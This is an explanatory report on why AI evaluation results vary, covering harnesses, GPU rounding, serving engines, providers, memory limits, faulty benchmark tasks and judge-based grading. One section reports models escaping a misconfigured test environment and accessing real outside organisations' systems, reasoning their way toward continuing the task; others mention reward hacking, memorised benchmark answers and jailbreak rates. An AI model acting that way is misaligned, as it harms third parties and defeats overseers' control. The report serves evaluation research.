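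The argument for testing with the strongest harness is that attackers can choose their own. A test with tools that no competent attacker would use provides little evidence that a model cannot carry out a serious attack. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, the agent that many users will have. But strong harnesses take time to build and are harder to reproduce.

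A fixed harness is the better choice for claiming that a new model is more capable than its predecessor. To claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need the strongest harness they can reasonably build, a budget at least as large as the attacker's, and a score that levels off well below the threshold. The margin matters because people keep improving harnesses after a model's release, which can make the claim false even if the model doesn't change.

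Neither choice is enough to show that a product behaves acceptably. An evaluator measuring ability can take the best score from several harnesses, but good behaviour in one harness gives no assurance about another, as Opus 4.6's sycophancy results show. The developer has to test the harness that customers will use. If customers can build their own, the developer should limit the claim to the setups it has tested.

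## How hardware and serving software change results

Two evaluators can give the same model the same harness and budget and still get different scores, because their computers may not do exactly the same calculations. The smallest differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

In the first sum, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which the computer rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. In the second sum, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Three digits is realistic because many language models run in BF16, a number format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits.

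### From a rounding error to a different answer

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into parts and add them at the same time. How a GPU splits the sum depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests that the server handles together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server gives identical results if it receives identical requests in an identical batch. But customers can't control who else is using the server, so the arithmetic for the same prompt may vary slightly between runs. According to a summary of the paper on OpenAI's community forum, the researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. After they rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were the same.

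The type of chip can also change results, for a similar reason. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that the software chooses different routines for different GPUs, and that Nvidia's matrix units round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. They wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, and in seven test cases these gave identical results on three generations of chip. The routines cover the layers that do most of the arithmetic, but not the whole model.

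They also found that a date in the prompt caused differences that looked like a hardware effect. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so a series of tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts before and after midnight. This alone made answers differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

A rounding error affects the answer only if it changes which token the model picks. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same answer every time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it did not. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question,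 "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have". Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the two answers could then be quite different.

Small numerical differences are most likely to change a model's output when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in four models on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A model that reasons at length before answering passes through more near-ties than one that replies in a few words, so its answers are more likely to differ between runs.

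### Number formats and serving engines

Yuan and colleagues tested how much this affects scores. They ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated all 12 in three number formats. On AIME'24, a set of competition math problems, the scores of a small DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16. In FP32, which holds about seven significant digits, the standard deviation was zero.

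The 9.15 points are less serious than they seem, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. Averaging over many runs also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling on AIME'24, the standard deviation of this model's BF16 score across configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs averaged and 0.4 points with 64. FP32 is a more direct remedy, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs.

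The engine is the program that runs on the chip, loads a model and generates its replies. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines with a reference implementation in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks and repeated each test with 12 random seeds. All tests used the same type of GPU, temperature zero and a batch size of one.

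The largest gap was 16.6 points. The same DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reference implementation and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Most of the gap came from how Ollama handled the prompt and repeated words, rather than from rounding. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalized repeated words, which damaged the model's written reasoning, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

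Rounding and similar effects caused smaller differences. Individual changes to how an engine stored or combined numbers raised some GPQA-Diamond scores and lowered others, by up to 3.5 points, or seven of the benchmark's 198 questions. In 19 of 20 cases, the models' ranking on a benchmark was the same as with the reference implementation, mostly because their scores were far apart to begin with. Many answers can also change while the overall score stays similar, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

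In a small safety test by Pape and colleagues, jailbreak success rates against the DeepSeek model differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted jailbreaks consistently. The rate was 51.8% with vLLM, one of the most widely used engines, so the DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak whichever engine ran it. The choice of engine would matter more to a developer who had promised to keep the rate below some limit and was close to it.

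These experiments used small open models. Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't repeat them on those companies' frontier models because they can't change the serving software, so the size of the effect on those models is unknown. The developers probably avoid the most basic faults, since they know which settings each model needs.

### The same model from different providers

Many evaluators pay a provider to run open models and send it their questions over an API. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs for each, and found that every model's scores differed between providers. The widest spread that The Decoder describes was for GLM-4.6, which Epoch AI tested through 15 providers. It scored around 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own API, and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

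GLM-4.6 did not know half as much science at Mancer. Epoch AI traced the errors to several faults:

- Some providers refused requests that arrived too quickly.
- Some returned empty replies or cut them off early.
- Some enforced a lower limit on the length of replies than they advertised, so the model ran out of room before it could answer.
- Settings got lost on the way. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting that tells gpt-oss how hard to think, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

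Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which made the gaps larger. For the scores it normally publishes, it instead almost always reruns the test until no errors remain. This practice catches refused requests, because they leave an error message. But a reply that is cut off or a setting that never arrives may leave no message, so the result looks like a weak answer from the model.

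Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. This complicates safety testing because evaluators most want results in the days around a release, when providers have had the least time to fix problems in their serving software. Even the choice of interface to the same model can affect scores. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

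The direction of the error depends on the test. If a provider cuts off replies, a model will do worse on questions about weapons or hacking and will look less dangerous. In a test of refusals, a careless grader may count an empty reply as harmless, which also favours the developer's claim that the model is safe.

### Memory limits on the test machines

An agent also needs a machine to work on, with its own memory and processors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports what the company's engineers found when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off part of a larger machine, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

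Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that manages containers has two settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary jump in memory use could end a run that was going well. The public leaderboard used a system that allowed such jumps.

The engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. They kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Three of the settings are enough to show the pattern:

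| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources make the test more reliable without making the tasks easier. Fewer containers crash, and the change in the score was small enough to be chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic says, based on what its engineers saw in the runs, that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution. The scores alone do not establish this. Crashes fell by 3.7 points, so if half of the rescued runs had succeeded, the score would have risen by just under 2 points, which is about what happened.

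How an evaluator should correct for crashes depends on whether the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs and 6 others crash. If the crashes were random, the evaluator can leave them out and report 50 of 94, or 53%. If all six runs were going to fail, the right figure is 50%, and leaving them out makes the score too high. Rerunning the six on a larger machine would show whether they fail without the crash.

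Beyond three times the recommended amount, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents doing things that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The task therefore measures whether a model can work economically when the limit is strict, and whether it can use the available resources when the limit is generous.

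Both are reasonable to measure. As with harnesses, a claim that a model cannot carry out some attack needs generous limits, and a comparison of two models needs the same limits for both.

The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It also found the Terminal-Bench pattern in other Claude models, though its size varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies. Its engineers noticed that pass rates also changed with the time of day, probably because the API was slower when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this.

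Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount of resources and the limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The organisers of Terminal-Bench did something close to this for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, chose settings that did not affect the final scores, and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration. The organisers count a change of resources as a change to the test, so models must be rerun before their scores can be compared with version 4.0 results.

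After calibration, most frontier models rarely or never run out of time on Terminal-Bench, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and it also had trouble keeping its replies within the length limit. The organisers had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies, so Sonnet 5's score may still be a little low.

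### How much scores vary from run to run

An agent rarely does the same thing twice, even on the same machines and software. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the combinations. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the gap.

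In one example at temperature zero, a model had to add a feature to Django, a popular tool for building websites. Its first 93 tokens were the same in two runs. In one run, it then wrote that it would search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

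Longer tasks have more such turning points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents use ordinary business software, reports that one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across repeated runs, although the researchers reset the software to the same state each time. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications.

This kind of variation is less of a concern when evaluators report a proper margin of error. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems on average, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard-error formula for a single run of 500 problems gives 2.1 points (√(0.344 × 0.656/500) ≈ 0.021). This figure is larger because it allows for chance in the choice of problems as well as in the runs, so an interval based on it already covers the variation between runs. Readers who see a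 2-point improvement reported without an interval could mistake chance for a real improvement.

To detect a true difference of δ points between two agents on the same problems, when scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, each agent needs about this many runs of the whole benchmark:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

With σ = 1.5, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level takes 36 runs for a difference of 1 point, 9 runs for 2 points and 2 runs for 5 points.

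Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. The agent that averaged 34.4% solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The at-least-once rate matters more when testing for a dangerous ability, since attackers can retry, while the all-five rate matters more when testing whether an agent follows a safety rule.

### When a shift changes a safety claim

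How much these effects matter depends mainly on how far the score is from the danger threshold. Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 40% on a hacking test. If its model scores 12%, gaining 6 points from larger machines and 3 from a lucky run would still leave it far below the threshold. If the model scores 37%, either gain could raise it to 40% or more. Claims that one model is slightly safer or more capable than another are also vulnerable, because they rest on small differences in score. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks with scepticism unless both models ran under the same documented conditions.

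No sensible margin would cover serving faults. A model that should score 80% but scores 38% because its replies were cut off would fall below the same 40% threshold and pass. The evaluator has to find the fault, for instance by reading a sample of the lowest-scoring transcripts and checking that the replies are complete.

A shift of 2 points is small next to a score of 50%, but it is twenty times a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand. There is some reason to expect smaller shifts when misbehaviour is rare. A model that almost never misbehaves probably gives the first step of the bad behaviour a very low probability, and Fu and colleagues found that rounding has little effect on such probabilities. In a long agent run, though, an early near-tie between tokens could lead the model into a situation where misbehaviour is more likely. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

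Rerunning a test is the obvious check, but what it reveals depends on what the evaluator changes.

| What the evaluator does | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the test on the same set-up | Luck in individual runs | Any fault that affects every run |
| Repeats it at other hours and on other days | Effects of traffic and temporary breakdowns | Wrong settings that never change |
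| Uses another engine or provider | Hidden defaults, lost settings, shortened replies | Faults that both share |
| Raises the memory and time limits | Whether the limits are holding the model back | Faults in how the model is served |

Ollama's score on GSM8K shows why the first row is not enough. The DeepSeek model running on Ollama scored 61.9% with each of the 12 seeds, so an evaluator who had only repeated the test would have reported a very precise result that was 16.6 points below the reference.

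An outside evaluator of a closed model usually cannot change the engine or the provider. The evaluator could, however, send a fixed set of short, ordinary questions before and after the safety tests and compare the score with one the developer obtained on its own machines. A large gap would suggest a serving fault, which the evaluator could raise with the developer before drawing conclusions from the safety tests. A matching score would be weaker evidence that the model was served correctly, since short questions would not expose a fault that appears only in long sessions.

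## How results change as tasks, models and records change over time

Comparing scores from two dates works only if the test and the model stayed the same, and often neither did. Evaluators correct faulty tasks, upgrade their test software and raise token limits, usually without renaming the benchmark. Developers update models under the same name, so "ChatGPT" refers to different systems in a paper from early 2023 and one from 2026.

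The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives an idea of how often an evaluation can change. In November 2025, Epoch AI began accepting runs of this mathematics benchmark in which up to 2% of the samples had failed. It upgraded the test software in December and again in January 2026. Later it noticed that several models had correctly answered a sample problem as written, but that the wording did not match what the problem's author had meant to ask. It corrected the problem and adjusted some models' scores. Epoch AI raised the version number as it made these changes, so readers can see which scores come from different versions. Other changes happen early in a project and are easier to miss. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, mentions in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had to fix faults in its test framework during its first large runs.

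A test can change overnight without anyone editing it. Llama 3.2's template, for example, inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the resulting differences could be mistaken for an effect of the random seed. They set Llama's date to a fixed value in every run they reported. The other two models in their accuracy tests had no date in their templates.

### Faulty tasks in three well-known benchmarks

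SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, was already a repaired version of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and chose 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the other seven had assorted faults.

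The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, where faults are probably most common. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems, some of which may have tests so weak that a poor fix passes.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, scores could not rise above about 84%. But some models' training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some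 tasks. Strict tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and the total score doesn't show the size of either effect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken lies between the two results. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index.

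The best model already scored 80.3% on these 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, the model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the set. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, which was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code.

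FrontierMath had errors in an even larger share of its problems. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Benchmark | Size | What reviewers examined | Faulty problems |
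|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | At least 82 (59.4% of 138, 16.4% of 500) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 to 249 (27.4% to 34.1% of 731) |
| FrontierMath | 350 | The whole set, with AI assistance | 147 (42% of 350) |

Correcting errors in a benchmark makes progress harder to measure. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's score of 88% on the repaired Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The earlier score may have come from the unrepaired set, in which 19 of the 50 problems had errors. Even if those errors kept Opus 4.5 from solving any of the 19, it solved fewer than five of the other 31, or less than about 16%. The repair would therefore explain only a small part of the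 gain.

Faulty tasks can also change a safety verdict. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that solves 60% of the rest scores 42% overall, which is below a danger threshold of 50%.

### Linking a repaired test to the old one

Evaluators can link two versions of a benchmark by running the same models on both. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks were impossible until someone repaired them, and the repaired tasks are about as hard as the others. Three models that solved 28, 42 and 56 tasks on the old version would solve 40, 60 and 80 on the new one. Because their scores rise by different amounts (12, 18 and 24 points), the evaluator here should divide old scores by 0.7 rather than add a fixed number of points. A retired model that scored 35% on the old version would then have an estimated score of 50% on the new one.

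Another method is to compare models only on the tasks that stayed the same. FrontierMath has 203 such problems, so Epoch AI could compare old and new models on them without rerunning the old models, as long as it has each model's result on each problem. The comparison would cover only those 203 problems, which may be easier or harder on average than the ones with errors.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the link between two versions as an equation:

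g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + ε

Here g is the scale on which the analyst compares scores, such as raw percentages or logarithms, α is a constant shift, β is the slope, and ε is the remaining error. If β is 1, every model's score moves by the same amount on that scale. In the invented example, each score grows by the same factor, so β is about 1.43 for raw percentages but exactly 1 for logarithms.

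Costa applied the equation to seven systems with time horizons on both of METR's task suites, 1.0 and 1.1. With both horizons on a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a model with eight times another's horizon on the old suite would have about twelve times the other's horizon on the new one (8^1.206 ≈ 12.3), so the same models would seem to have improved faster on the new suite.

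Seven systems are too few to measure the slope well. Costa calculates that seven would reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems. He also treats the old scores as exact, although they contain errors too. He recommends choosing models from several developers and across the whole range of old scores, since a link based on weak models may not hold for strong ones.

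The choice of scale can matter more than the number of models. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 for raw percentages, 1.98 for logarithms and 0.98 for log-odds, which statisticians often use for percentages. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests measure different things whichever scale is used.

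### Forecasts and outdated models

Developers who use tests to decide whether to keep training need to forecast what the next model will be able to do. One way is to relate past models' abilities to the computing power used to train them. Costa began a forecasting project but ended up auditing the public data instead. He compiled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and METR's time horizons. Of these systems, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both.

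Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with openly available weights had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A line fitted to those seven systems' data would not show whether compute, better data or better training methods caused the improvement. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 test results and similar measurements in the record, so a fault in its tasks could affect many of them at once.

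Costa chose the systems himself and warns that the list is incomplete. Developers know how much compute they used, so they may have much better data for their own forecasts. His audit is stronger evidence that outsiders cannot check such forecasts than that nobody can make them.

Academic papers often test models that are no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers and selected 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding. Gringras and Salahshoor then compared each paper's main model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

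Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points on the index. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. However, many of the test dates are estimates, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models, so this smaller figure may not be typical either, which leaves the size of the gap uncertain even though its direction is fairly secure.

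An old result can still be correct about the model that produced it, but it can mislead readers who apply it to current models. Authors often encourage them to do so. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Of 524 papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 111 said whether it was on. Someone who cites such a paper as evidence that AI lacks a dangerous ability may be relying on a test of an outdated model in its weakest setting. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with newer models, so they do not know how many conclusions would change.

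### Finding out that a test was not isolated

Reviewers can find mistakes in stored transcripts that nobody suspected when the test took place. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment, which led Anthropic to search its own past cyber evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within two days, the reviewers had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

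All six runs used an environment from the security company Irregular. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. OpenAI learned from Irregular that the same fault had affected tests of its models. Checking the instructions would not have revealed the error, because they repeated the evaluators' mistaken belief about the network, but the transcripts recorded what the network actually did.

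Anthropic could review past runs because it generally stores transcripts of its benchmark evaluations. Reading a small sample would probably have missed the six runs, which were among 141,006. A person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of them.

Anthropic reported in September that the large review was also incomplete, because its search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

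Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single outputs from the run without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system.

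Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task, and that the model was reckless. The experiments are stronger evidence for this explanation than the written reasoning was for the first one, but they do not establish what the model believed. Anthropic could do them only because it had the complete transcript and could still run the same model.

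### What to keep for a later check

Costa lists details that researchers should report, as do Gringras and Salahshoor. The table combines their main items with records that would help find the other faults described so far.

| Record | Use in a later check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and date of the test | Establish which model the name referred to |
| Version of the task set, and the result on every task | Recalculate the score after someone repairs a task |
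| The full prompt as the model received it | Find a date or an extra marker that a template added |
| Harness, tools, reasoning setting and budget | Repeat the test, or judge whether the set-up was too weak |
| Versions of the test software and serving engine, type of chip, memory limits | Trace a change in scores to the machines |
| Network settings and a log of outside connections | Check whether the environment was really isolated |
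| Complete transcripts, including crashed and discarded runs | Search for faults that nobody knew about at the time |
| Version of the grader, its decisions, and the rules for leaving out runs | Grade the runs again |

Evaluators need both the settings and the log because the real connection may differ from the intended one, as it did in Irregular's environment. They also need to know where all their transcripts are. Anthropic's first search failed partly because it did not cover every transcript. Storing this much material costs money. Some of it may also be too dangerous to publish, so evaluators have to decide separately what outsiders may see.

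Once a closed model is retired, an outsider with complete records could regrade its transcripts but could not test it with a better harness or on a repaired benchmark. Costa suggests regularly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can keep and run again. If the panel's scores jumped when a new version of a benchmark came out, the cause would be the test, because the models would not have changed. The panel would be less useful for linking scores at the top of the scale if the strongest models were all closed.

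## How grading and statistics turn runs into a figure

An evaluator who has kept complete transcripts can regrade them, and often has good reason to, because one faulty grading rule can affect hundreds of runs. Reasonable people can also combine the same grades into very different figures.

### Correcting for a fallible grader

Evaluators often use a language model, known as a judge, to grade transcripts because people would take too long to read them all. Suppose a judge looks for misbehaviour in 1,000 runs and flags 100 of them. The true number of failures depends on two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. The flagged runs are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

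observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to the 100 flagged runs, with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Specificity | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Real failures missed | True failure rate |
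|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 53 | 47 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 99% | 91 | 9 | 10 | 10.1% |

Small errors in the specificity therefore matter a lot, and measuring it well takes many human grades. If experts identify 100 acceptable runs and the judge wrongly flagged three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's specificity is about 91% to 99%. The true failure rate could then be between about 2% and 10.5%.

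False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs are real failures, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag 90 of them along with 999 acceptable runs. People can check the flagged runs and remove the false alarms. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR looks for reward hacking this way. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. However, reviewers who read only flagged runs would never see the ten failures that the judge in the example missed.

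### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, a measure of the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points when J is 0.85 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

Evaluators may also measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this practice with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Judges marked the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare each accuracy estimate with the true accuracy. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded from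 the marks of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen 2.5's (J = 0.38). Using the same error rates for both models made an already wrong result worse and gave an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma 3. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

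Prediction-powered inference does better when the judge is poor. People grade a sample of the model's own runs, and the judge grades both the sample and the rest. The evaluator takes the human result and adds the judge's result on the rest minus its result on the sample. For example, if people find failures in 6% of the sample, and the judge flags 9% of the sample and 10% of the other runs, the estimate is 6 + (10 − 9) = 7%. The version that Fiedler used gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is less reliable, so if the judge is useless, the estimate stays close to the 6% that people found. This version was the only method in the table to get the direction right on biology, although its interval narrowly missed the true value.

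Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim when they are poor. Many evaluators instead report how closely the judge agrees with people, then run ordinary statistical tests on its scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that these tests too often detect differences that do not exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of such false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a slight, consistent preference, such as for longer answers, produces a statistically significant difference.

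Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered inference automatically and gives no results unless it has at least 15 human grades. He suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

Adding judges may help less than it seems to. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time, but only 90% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which proposes a method for grading open-ended answers, warns that language models share training data and conventions, so their errors may be correlated and their agreement misleading.

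### Regrading the physics benchmarks

Grading programs that follow fixed rules also make mistakes. One question in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the program compared how the two expressions were written and gave Sol no marks.

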